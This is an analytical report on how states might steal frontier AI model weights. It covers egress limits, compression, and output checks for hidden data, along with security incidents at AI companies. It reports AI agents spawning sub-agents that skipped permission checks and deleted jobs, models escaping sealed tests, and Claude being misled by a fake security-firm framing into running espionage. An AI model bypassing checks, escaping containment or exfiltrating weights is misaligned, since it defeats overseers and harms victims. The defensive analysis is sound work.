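They also allow for a company that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights because it thinks the weights are in greater danger. That could be reasonable, but the company would have to accept that a state might learn how to build the next model even if it fails to steal the current one.

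### How long it takes to move the weights

An intruder who can read the weights still has to move them. The basic relation is simple:

time = size / rate

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte (eight bits), would occupy one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring it would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

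An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the company's network. If the company cuts the permitted rate to a hundredth, the theft takes a hundred times as long, however the intruder got in. A tight enough limit can turn an overnight theft into one that takes months. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before any human can react, leaks over days or weeks that a security team may be able to stop, and leaks over months or years, after which the model may no longer be worth having.

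Extra time helps the defender only if someone is looking for the intruder. Brown and colleagues assume the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, so the thief finishes a transfer lasting T days with probability (1 − p)^T. The next table applies their formula to the invented model.

| Chance of detection per day | Thief finishes in 22 hours | Thief finishes in 93 days |
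|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.57% | 99.5% | 59% |
| 5% | 95% | Under 1% |

Brown and colleagues assumed 0.1%, reasoning that a careful attacker would keep the risk low. The middle row uses the daily rate that would produce the median stay of 122 days that Mandiant reports for spies. Moving large files is riskier than staying in a network without moving them, so the real chance of detection may be higher. Even so, a 93-day delay gives little protection to a company that is no better than average at finding spies.

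A company that sells access to its model can't set the limit at 1 megabit a second, because sending customers their answers takes more than that. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users who each receive about ten pages of text a day, which requires about 280 megabits a second on average. An intruder who took over all of that traffic could get the hypothetical model out in eight hours, but customers would notice at once that their answers had stopped.

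The practical alternative is to hide pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers sent to accounts the intruder controls, but this is much slower. Brown and colleagues set upper bounds on how many accounts an intruder could run and how much hidden data the answers could carry. At those bounds, extracting a model of the size they assume for GPT-4 would take about 16 years through text alone, or about four months if each user also received one image a day.

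Images, voice and video require a higher limit than text, so a company's choice of products affects how well it can guard its weights. Brown and colleagues suggest putting a separate limit on the link between the servers that hold the language model and those that produce other media, so that the weights would sit behind a connection that carries only text.

### What compression changes

A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Companies often compress models by a factor of two to four to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept slow and costly unpacking, and Brown and colleagues found that this allows much heavier compression.

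The paper's best measured result is for a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Compressing it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but the figures work out to about 14-fold. A model with 7 billion parameters lost more, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter and still scoring five points below the original at 3 bits. The researchers used much less computing to restore this larger model, which may explain part of the loss.

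The paper's larger compression factors are less certain. Brown and colleagues suggest that attackers could compress weights 100-fold, and perhaps 160-fold for a model with 70 billion parameters. For that model, they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals and did not fully test whether it still performed well. They tested nothing near the size of a frontier model.

If the invented frontier model compressed as well as the smallest model did, it would shrink only about sevenfold, because it already uses just 8 bits per parameter. The transfer would then take 13 days instead of 93 at 1 megabit a second, and about three hours instead of 22 at 100 megabits a second. A company that calculated its egress limit from the full file size would have about a seventh of the time it expected, and would have to lower the limit sevenfold to get that time back.

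Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, looked promising, but the researchers then found a way to undo much of the rearrangement. The most successful defence was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy leaked. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark could help a company find out how a theft happened, but it would matter little to a foreign intelligence service that already has the model.

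### Checking outputs for hidden data

If intruders have to hide weights in a model's answers, the company can check those answers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, base their check on how a language model makes random choices. The computer derives these choices from a starting number called a seed, so rerunning the model with the same prompt and seed should produce almost the same text.

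In one design, the company records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of these records, runs the prompts again on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results. An answer with hidden data will contain words that the model would not have chosen. The match is never perfect, because tiny rounding differences between runs sometimes change a word, but an intruder can hide only a little information in that variation without getting caught.

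Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an intruder trying to stay hidden could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives two different false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. For a service with millions of answers a day, that difference could determine whether staff can investigate the alarms.

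The calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. A thief who could compress the one-terabyte file to a seventh of its size would need about 29 days instead of 200, which still gives the defender far more time than a few hours.

Its other assumptions are more demanding. Rinberg and colleagues assume that:

- the intruder has no side channels and does not physically steal the hardware;
- the checking server and its software are trustworthy;
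- nobody can alter the logs unnoticed;
- the intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the company will check;
- every message that leaves the data centre belongs to a recorded prompt.

These conditions could plausibly hold against an intruder who has taken over only the servers that produce answers. Rinberg and colleagues present the scheme mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4. A top-priority state operation would have the time and staff to attack the logs or the checking server first.

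### Ways round an egress limit

An egress limit slows data only on the connections it covers. An insider who can reach the hardware may be able to copy the weights to a storage device and carry them out, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude such insiders from their model. To stop them, the company needs searches, guards and rules about who may enter. Physical access is one of the areas where a top-priority state operation scores much better than a gang.

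A company may tightly limit how fast data can leave its main servers while copies of the weights are also stored in a backup, a research cluster or a partner's data centre that can send data out faster. Finding a less secure copy is one of the routes for which RAND gave even ordinary state operations a 5. Every place that holds the weights therefore needs its own transfer limit.

Jain and colleagues point out that a model provider renting hardware in a cloud data centre may control its own software but not the surrounding machines and cables. They describe attacks from another customer's computer, from another customer's AI chip on the same internal network, and from a device attached to the hardware. In each case the thief reads the weights from outside the provider's system and can send them out over a different connection, so the provider's egress limit doesn't apply.

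A protection called confidential computing encrypts data as it moves between chips and restricts who can read their memory. According to Jain and colleagues, it adds delays of about 10% to 20%, and most models in use today run without it. It also leaves the weights unencrypted inside the AI chip's memory. Their system, CloakLM, scatters the weights in memory so that a stolen copy is hard to reassemble, with little loss of speed in their tests. It is meant only to make theft harder, and it does not protect against an intruder who controls the operating system of the machine running the model.

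Distillation gets past both egress limits and output checks because the thief needs only the model's genuine answers. The traffic looks like that of a paying customer, and running the prompts again would confirm that the model produced the text. However, Brown and colleagues note that the resulting imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original.

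## Why have money and skill not closed the gap?

In May 2025 about one in twenty Anthropic employees worked on security or related work, yet the company still does not promise to stop a state that targets it. One reason is that any large computer system is easier to attack than to defend. The other is that strong security would require an AI company to give things up, mostly time.

### One open route is enough

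Attackers need to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Brundage adds in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that they have strong incentives and enormous resources. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about a billion dollars.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of routes matters. Suppose that a company faces all 38 routes on RAND's list, that each has the same chance p of success, and that the routes are independent, so success or failure on one does not affect the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

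1 − (1 − p)^38

If each of the 38 routes has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. At 1% each, it is about 32%. To bring the overall chance down to 5%, the company would have to hold every route to about 0.135%, or one chance in 740. Neglecting one route also undoes much of the work on the others. If 37 routes are at 1% and one is at 50%, the overall chance rises from 32% to 66%.

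These percentages are invented, and RAND's scores are too coarse to supply real ones.

Real routes are not independent either. The formula overestimates the total when many routes depend on the same defence, because they tend to work or fail together. It can also overestimate the total because staff who catch an intruder on one route may then block the others. It underestimates the total when failed attempts help later ones. For example, an email that fools nobody may still reveal which software the company uses. As long as each route's overall chance stays at 1%, the total must be between 1% (if all the routes work or fail together) and 38% (if no two ever work at once).

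How often the attacker can try and how many barriers stand in the way matter at least as much. The table extends the invented example to three separate campaigns, and to a theft in which the attacker must get past three barriers in turn, with 38 independent routes past each.

| Chance per route | One campaign passes one barrier | At least one of three campaigns passes one barrier | One campaign passes three barriers in a row |
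|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 1% | 32% | 68% | 3% |
| 0.135% | 5% | 14% | 0.01% |

A state can try again after a failed attack, which gives it an advantage. Layers of defence help the company because a real theft would usually require getting past several of them. But layers help most when each is already fairly strong. They also have to be separate, since one stolen administrator password may otherwise get an attacker through all of them.

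No company can watch every route equally closely. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor Anthropic runs on its own AI agents samples 25% of high-impact actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This monitor looks for misbehaving models, not spies, but a security team has to ration its attention in the same way, and a patient intruder can look for the places the team watches least.

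### Suppliers outside the company's control

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic sorted attacks on its weights into six categories: breaking into staff devices, supply-chain attacks, physical attacks, compromising cloud infrastructure, gaining higher privileges, and moving data out. Other companies control much of the defence for supply chains and cloud infrastructure.

An AI company that rents computing power can write security terms into the contract and check that its provider follows them, but it cannot rewrite the provider's software or choose the guards at its data centres. It can only partly inspect the design and built-in software of the chips it buys. Its researchers also rely on a lot of open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. Brundage notes that so many dependencies make an AI supply chain hard to understand, let alone protect.

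The company could write its own replacements for outside code, but they might not be safer. A popular program has thousands of users who find and report its flaws, while a new internal tool has only the company's staff. Replacing everything would also take engineers away from other work, including other security work.

### Research that depends on quick access

Brundage argues that the main drawback of security is that it slows people down. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute, and if a company divides up its knowledge, fewer people look at each problem, so some problems take longer to solve. Strict rules are workable for nuclear weapons, which are well defined and change little over decades, but AI researchers change their systems constantly and need to talk to one another about them. Brundage adds that even fairly standard requests, such as using a company phone,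 annoy employees.

Anthropic's security standard does not cover threats from insiders who have access to systems that process model weights, and the number of people with such access is not public. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt guessed that it could be a high fraction of employees if such access includes any way of working on weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. He doubted that Anthropic could in that case be highly protected even against organised criminals. An outsider who takes over an employee's computer may get much of that employee's access without recruiting anyone.

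Brundage, by contrast, thinks that very little work with AI, including the companies' own research, requires anyone to handle the weights directly. The two views are compatible, because employees may have more access than they need. If so, a company could reduce the conflict between speed and security by building interfaces that let staff run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. The conflict would remain for research that involves changing or examining the weights themselves.

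An accident at Anthropic shows how shortcuts accumulate. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic was not monitoring any of them. Staff found out when one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. An intruder in the same position would also have met few checks and left few traces.

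### Staff who cannot all get a clearance

Governments limit secret work to people with security clearances, which they grant after a background check. Brundage thinks requiring clearances for everyone at a frontier AI company is unworkable because so many of the most important people there are not US citizens. A company that excluded them might lose the research lead it was trying to protect.

The objection is weaker if the rule covers only the few employees who can copy weights, because a company could restrict those jobs without restricting most of its researchers. But this would do much less to protect algorithmic insights.

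Security clearances would not remove the risk from insiders, since cleared employees have leaked secrets too. Vetting also creates records that a spy would want. Brundage cites Chinese hackers' theft of millions of clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Applicants list debts, relationships and foreign contacts on these forms, so the stolen files could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach.

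### Why no company wants to go first

Suppose two AI companies are equally advanced, and strong security would set either of them back by three months. They would stay level if both adopted it, but a company that adopted it alone would fall three months behind. Each would therefore prefer the other to go first, even if both would be better off with their models safe from theft by foreign states.

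Three months is a long time in the AI industry. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. He thought a company could not accept security measures that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival. Most individual measures are far less disruptive, so companies add them gradually and do as much as they think they can without falling behind. He expected these efforts to fall short of what would stop a sophisticated state.

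The company also bears only part of the harm from a theft. Its customers and the country's security may suffer while the company loses neither money nor reputation, particularly if the public never hears of the theft. The company has more incentive to prevent ordinary crime, because a ransomware attack or a leak to a competitor hurts it directly. This may help explain why the leading companies are close to SL3, the level meant to defend against crime syndicates and insiders, and have gone no further.

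Anthropic's safety policy reflects the same pressure. According to GovAI, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise, it said, it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. GovAI lists a RAND security level among the affected measures.

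Anthropic's argument could be right, but it is convenient for the company, and every competitor could make it too. If they all reason this way, none will reach the level of security that each says it would accept if the others did. Some people therefore want the government to pay for better security or require it.

### Why Anthropic expects the task to get harder

In its August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, Anthropic gave three reasons why protecting weights becomes more difficult over time.

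**The company has more places to defend.** It keeps adding computing capacity at different providers, some of which have less mature security than others. In another invented example, five sites each have a 1% chance of being broken into. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is broken into is about 5%. Adding a sixth site with a 10% chance raises the total to about 14%, so the new site adds more risk than the other five together.

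**Models improve faster than defences mature.** Anthropic therefore expects the attackers who want its weights to become too sophisticated for it to stop reliably. This could happen because better models are worth more and attract stronger attackers, or because attackers use the models themselves. The second explanation has some support. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that AI lets attackers work faster and on more of a target's systems with fewer resources. ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI and security policy, judges that AI currently favours attackers in software security and may do so for some time.

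**Theft becomes more attractive as other methods get harder.** Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities without its safeguards. A state that can no longer copy a model by training its own on the answers has more reason to steal the weights, so Anthropic could face more theft attempts as it improves these defences.

The last of these is still partly a forecast, because distillation remains an option for now. Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase some of what Claude Fable 5 writes between actions, so that imitators learn less from it. In tests, this clearly reduced how much an imitator's model improved at coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. In July 2026 the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

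### What happened to well-defended targets outside AI

Three espionage campaigns suggest that experience is not enough to keep hackers out. Their targets were governments and large technology companies, which are older and more experienced than AI companies.

**SolarWinds (2020).** SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. By the company's timeline, intruders were inside its systems by September 2019. They altered the process that built Orion, so from March 2020 SolarWinds signed and distributed updates containing a hidden backdoor. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders went further into only a small share of these networks, including those of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

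The security company FireEye, one of the victims, uncovered the campaign in December 2020 after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. By then the intruders had gone undetected for about 15 months at SolarWinds and almost nine months among its customers. They got into the customers' systems when the customers installed a genuine update from a trusted supplier, which is standard security practice.

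Microsoft uses secret numbers called signing keys to confirm that logins are genuine. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a key they had obtained to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, published its findings on the breach in 2024.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after a manual replacement caused a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw allowed it to open organisations' accounts as well. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks before the State Department noticed in June 2023, using detailed logs that it paid extra for. Microsoft never established how or when they had obtained the key, so the theft may have gone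 unnoticed for much longer. A single key stolen from a cloud provider had let hackers get past its customers' defences, and Microsoft is also one of the providers through which customers use Claude.

In September 2025 Google disclosed that a group it suspected of working for China had used the Brickstorm backdoor against US law firms, software providers and other technology companies. The intruders stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days, hiding on network appliances and on servers that run virtual machines. At least one intrusion probably began with a zero-day, but in many cases the logs that would have shown how the intruders got in no longer existed.

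The group read the email of developers and system administrators, among others, and Google thought the group might use what it stole to find new zero-days and reach the victims' customers. After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a version of the backdoor set to stay dormant for months. A company may therefore believe it has removed an intruder who still has access.

None of the three campaigns depended on moving terabytes of data out of one network, so they are better evidence that a state could steal an AI company's know-how, messages or customer data than that it could steal the model weights. A limit on outbound data might give the defender more time to respond to an attempt to steal the weights.

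### Did these organisations simply make mistakes?

One can object that these cases show negligence, and that we can learn little from them about what a careful company could achieve. There is good evidence for this objection. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the Microsoft intrusion on a series of avoidable errors and found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking Orion's outgoing connections would have neutralised the SolarWinds malware. It had seen this work at some organisations, though it thought others could not operate that way. Brickstorm's victims could have kept their logs for longer and watched their appliances more closely.

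The cases also don't show how often such attacks fail, because they are all well-known successes and nobody publishes a full list of the operations that defenders stopped.

Any one of these mistakes is easy to avoid, but it is harder to avoid all of them across a whole company. Microsoft had pledged in 2021 to spend $20 billion on security over five years, so it did not lack money, and US agencies with long experience of foreign spies suffered further breaches in 2026. thezvi made a similar point about Anthropic's unmonitored agents, arguing that any particular blunder of that kind may not happen, but one of them certainly will. A company with thousands of systems and frequent changes will probably have some avoidable flaw at any given time, and a state has the resources to keep looking for it.

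Brundage accepts most of these difficulties but still thinks security can work for a few things that matter enough. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York. Root certificate authorities, the organisations that underpin the system for verifying websites, routinely protect their private keys, even though people all over the world depend on those keys every day. He believes companies could guard weights in a similar way, because the files are large and few people need to handle them. The data centre would have only a few narrow, closely monitored openings.

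The stolen Microsoft key complicates this comparison, since it was also a small secret that should have stayed in a protected system. Microsoft's leading theory was that errors had let the key leave that system and that the hackers had found it elsewhere. If that is right, the hackers did not have to break into the protected system. An AI company would likewise have to keep every copy of its weights inside its protected systems, including the copies its researchers and cloud partners use. Brundage is less optimistic about know-how, most of which he thinks would be too costly to protect.

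## What have known incidents at AI companies shown?

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The best-documented incidents at AI companies involved know-how or unauthorised use of a model, and the people behind them were apparently a lone hacker, an engineer, a few contractors and a criminal. These incidents are better evidence of ordinary weaknesses than of what a foreign intelligence service can do.

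### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how the company designed its AI technology. The details came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. There seems to be no public account of how the hacker got in or how OpenAI found out.

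OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 and also told the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. That may be right, but it is the company's own judgement, and by not telling the FBI it gave up a chance to check that judgement against classified intelligence.

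After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later disputed his description of its security.

The intruder got algorithmic insights without going near the weights. Outsiders don't know which ideas leaked or whether anyone used them.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

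Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, stole documents he could access through his job. According to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information could help someone build the machines that train models, though it did not include a model itself.

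While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. He then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports an allegation that Ding had an intern use his Google ID card while he was in China, to make it seem he was in the office.

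Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which does not say when. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, more than seven months after most of the copying and less than two weeks before he resigned. Google's discovery helped prosecutors convict him but came too late to keep the documents inside the company.

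An egress limit would not have helped either. At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text is about six megabytes, which takes less than a minute to send even at 1 megabit a second. Diagrams would make the files larger, but they would still be tiny compared with a frontier model.

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He thought no rational jury could have found such intent or knowledge from the evidence.

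The ruling depended heavily on dates. Prosecutors pointed out that in late 2023 Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and written that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also said he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Judge Chhabria answered that by the last months of 2023 Ding had only developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". By then he had finished the copying at issue. The judge also saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that he meant to give anyone there the secrets.

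On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000.

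Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, while MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction. In January the department called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Articles that repeat this are out of date unless the department's appeal succeeds.

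The government has meanwhile acted outside the courts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's claim that Zhisuan knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The State Department did not have to convince a jury, and its reported accusation is against companies, not the Chinese state.

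The public also does not know whether anyone in China received the documents. Ding's lawyer said in his closing argument that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. Even if that is true, Ding copied files for about a year while pursuing his own business. A spy service that recruited an engineer with the same access could have obtained the same documents, and would probably have hidden the theft more carefully.

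### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, people outside Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without permission. Anthropic had announced only a limited release for testing. Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, and Anthropic described an incident involving the same model in its August risk report. Other outlets' summaries of the two accounts don't make clear whether they describe the same event.

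Bloomberg's source was a person familiar with the matter, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier taken that information from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. Anthropic's version, as summarised by The Next Web, is that contractors obtained an API key, a secret code that lets software use a model.

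| | Bloomberg's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who got access | A private group on the chat service Discord, including a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Route | The worker's credentials and a guess about the model's location | A flaw that let the contractors obtain an API key |
| Duration | From the day of the announcement; the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview exposed for about two of them |
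| How others learned of it | A source told Bloomberg | Anthropic received an outside tip in April |
| Use of the model | Regular use, but not for cyberattacks | Use outside the contractors' assigned work |

The two accounts probably describe the same event. Both involve the same model, the same month, access through contractors, and an outsider who raised the alarm. Fortune says the group got in earlier in April, so by April 21 the group could have had the model for at most three weeks, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about two. Guessing the model's location and getting a key for it could also have been two steps in gaining access.

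Some details don't match, however. An evaluation contractor is not obviously the same thing as a data-labelling vendor, and Bloomberg described one contractor in a wider group, while Anthropic described several contractors. The timing is harder to explain. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared, and Anthropic had already told Bloomberg it was investigating. Bloomberg's information may have been slightly old. If not, contractors may have opened two separate routes to the same model within a few weeks.

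In either case, the people involved could use a model but did not have its weights. Anthropic said that nobody took weights or customer data or broke into its core networks. According to The Next Web, it had told reporters in April that it had no evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment. Anthropic was able to end the access within 90 minutes, which it could not have done if someone had copied the weights.

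Even so, the access was more dangerous than an ordinary customer's, because the model ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also admitted that, before April 2026, someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a job testing models for dangerous behaviour would have given them this access. Many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable of the would-be weapon-makers Anthropic plans for, so they were unlikely to stop a foreign agent with a well-prepared false identity.

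A state would probably find it easier to get a spy hired at a vendor with weak screening than at the AI company itself. The spy might learn how unreleased models behave and where the company runs them, but would need to take several more steps to reach the weights.

### The criminal who attacked about thirty companies

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a failed attack by one Russian-speaking criminal on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased model. The case supports The Cipher Brief's argument that unreleased models are especially attractive to thieves, though the attacker was a criminal, not a state.

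The attack's failure is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about how a company would fare against a state. Someone who attacks thirty companies in four days is looking for an easy way in and will probably move on when there isn't one. A state could spend much longer on one company, and it would have reason to avoid the attention that so many hurried attempts attract.

The threat report covers people who tried to use Anthropic's models for harmful purposes, and Anthropic calls its examples the most notable cases, not typical ones. The report might not include an intruder who used another company's model or no AI at all. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often criminals or states attack AI companies.

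### Ordinary weakness or state capability?

None of these incidents required a government's resources. On RAND's scale, Ding was an OC3 attacker because he was an insider with legitimate access. The contractors also had some legitimate access, but their work did not entitle them to use Mythos Preview as they did. The lone criminal would rank lower based on staff and time, as would the OpenAI hacker if the company was right about who it was.

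The weaknesses were also familiar. OpenAI's staff discussed valuable ideas on a system that an outsider broke into. A Google employee moved confidential files to a personal account, and Anthropic relied on vendors whose workers had more access than their jobs required. A company can reduce all of these risks without matching the skill of a foreign intelligence service.

We can still learn something about states from such cases, because a state can use nearly any method a gang can. If a contractor can get into a restricted model, a state that recruits the contractor probably can too. But a criminal's failure doesn't show that a state would fail, and a theft of messages or documents doesn't show that the attacker could also have taken the model's weights.

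Two other kinds of incident are not examples of a foreign state stealing model weights. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but no foreign state directed them. US agencies have also accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), but distillation does not involve taking the weights.

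The best evidence of what states can do therefore comes from their attacks on other targets, such as SolarWinds and Microsoft. The claim that states could also steal a frontier model's weights is an inference from those attacks and from expert judgement, though a reasonable one.

### What the lack of a public case can tell us

A thief who copies a model leaves the original files in place and working as before, so the company has to find traces of the copying. For the public to learn of a theft, somebody must notice it, work out what the intruder took and then disclose it or tell a journalist.

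Companies can fail to notice serious events even when they have records of them. In July 2026, Anthropic checked whether its models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, but only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem involving Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In the case of the biological-weapons filters, it had no log to check.

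A company that does notice a theft may keep quiet. The OpenAI intrusion became public only when the press reported it, about 15 months after executives told staff. A company may fear for its reputation, especially if it isn't sure how much the intruder took. Investigators may also want to watch the intruder without being noticed, and governments may keep a case secret to protect the source that identified the thief. This fits what many of RAND's interviewees said about the secrecy of high-end state attacks.

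Those who steal or receive a model's weights also have reasons to keep the theft secret. An intelligence service could run the model on its own computers without offering it to the public. A company that received the weights might release a suspiciously similar product, but it could also use the model only for research.

A short calculation shows how much weight the silence can bear. Let q be the chance we would give to a theft having happened before we considered the lack of a public case. Let d be the chance that such a theft, if it had happened, would be public by now. If nobody falsely confirms a theft, the chance that one happened despite the silence is:

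q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The table uses invented values to show what this means.

| Chance of a theft before considering the silence (q) | If 10% of thefts become public | If 50% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

Suppose a company would notice half of all thefts, and the public would hear about half of those. The public would then hear about only 25% of thefts. If someone initially put the chance that a theft had happened at 30%, the lack of public reports would lower their estimate only to about 24%, which gives them little reason to change their mind. But if a theft would almost certainly have become public, the lack of reports would be strong evidence that none had happened.

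Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can measure well how likely a theft is to be detected, but a theft of weights is probably easier to detect than a theft of know-how. The absence of a known weight theft is therefore somewhat more reassuring than the absence of a known theft of insights would be. In the OpenAI and Google cases, insights and technical documents did leak.

The Brickstorm intruders stayed hidden for more than a year on average, so a theft in 2026 might not become known until 2027 or later. The lack of reported thefts is therefore stronger evidence that older models weren't stolen than that newer ones weren't, but a rival would usually care most about the newest models.

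In the formula, the lack of a public case never raises the chance of a theft, however good states are at hiding their work, so it isn't a sign that states have succeeded. Anyone who claims that a state already has a frontier model's weights needs evidence of a particular theft, such as network logs, a copy of the files or a credible witness.

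## Is AI helping state hackers more than defenders?

AI probably helps attackers more than defenders currently. Attackers can use it to hit more targets in less time, while defenders still need time to fix the weaknesses they find. State hackers benefit too, but most documented attacks used ordinary weaknesses that a competent human team could already exploit.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

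In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation against roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and said they succeeded in a small number of cases.

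The attackers chose the targets and built software that gave Claude the work in small, innocent-looking pieces. They told Claude it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

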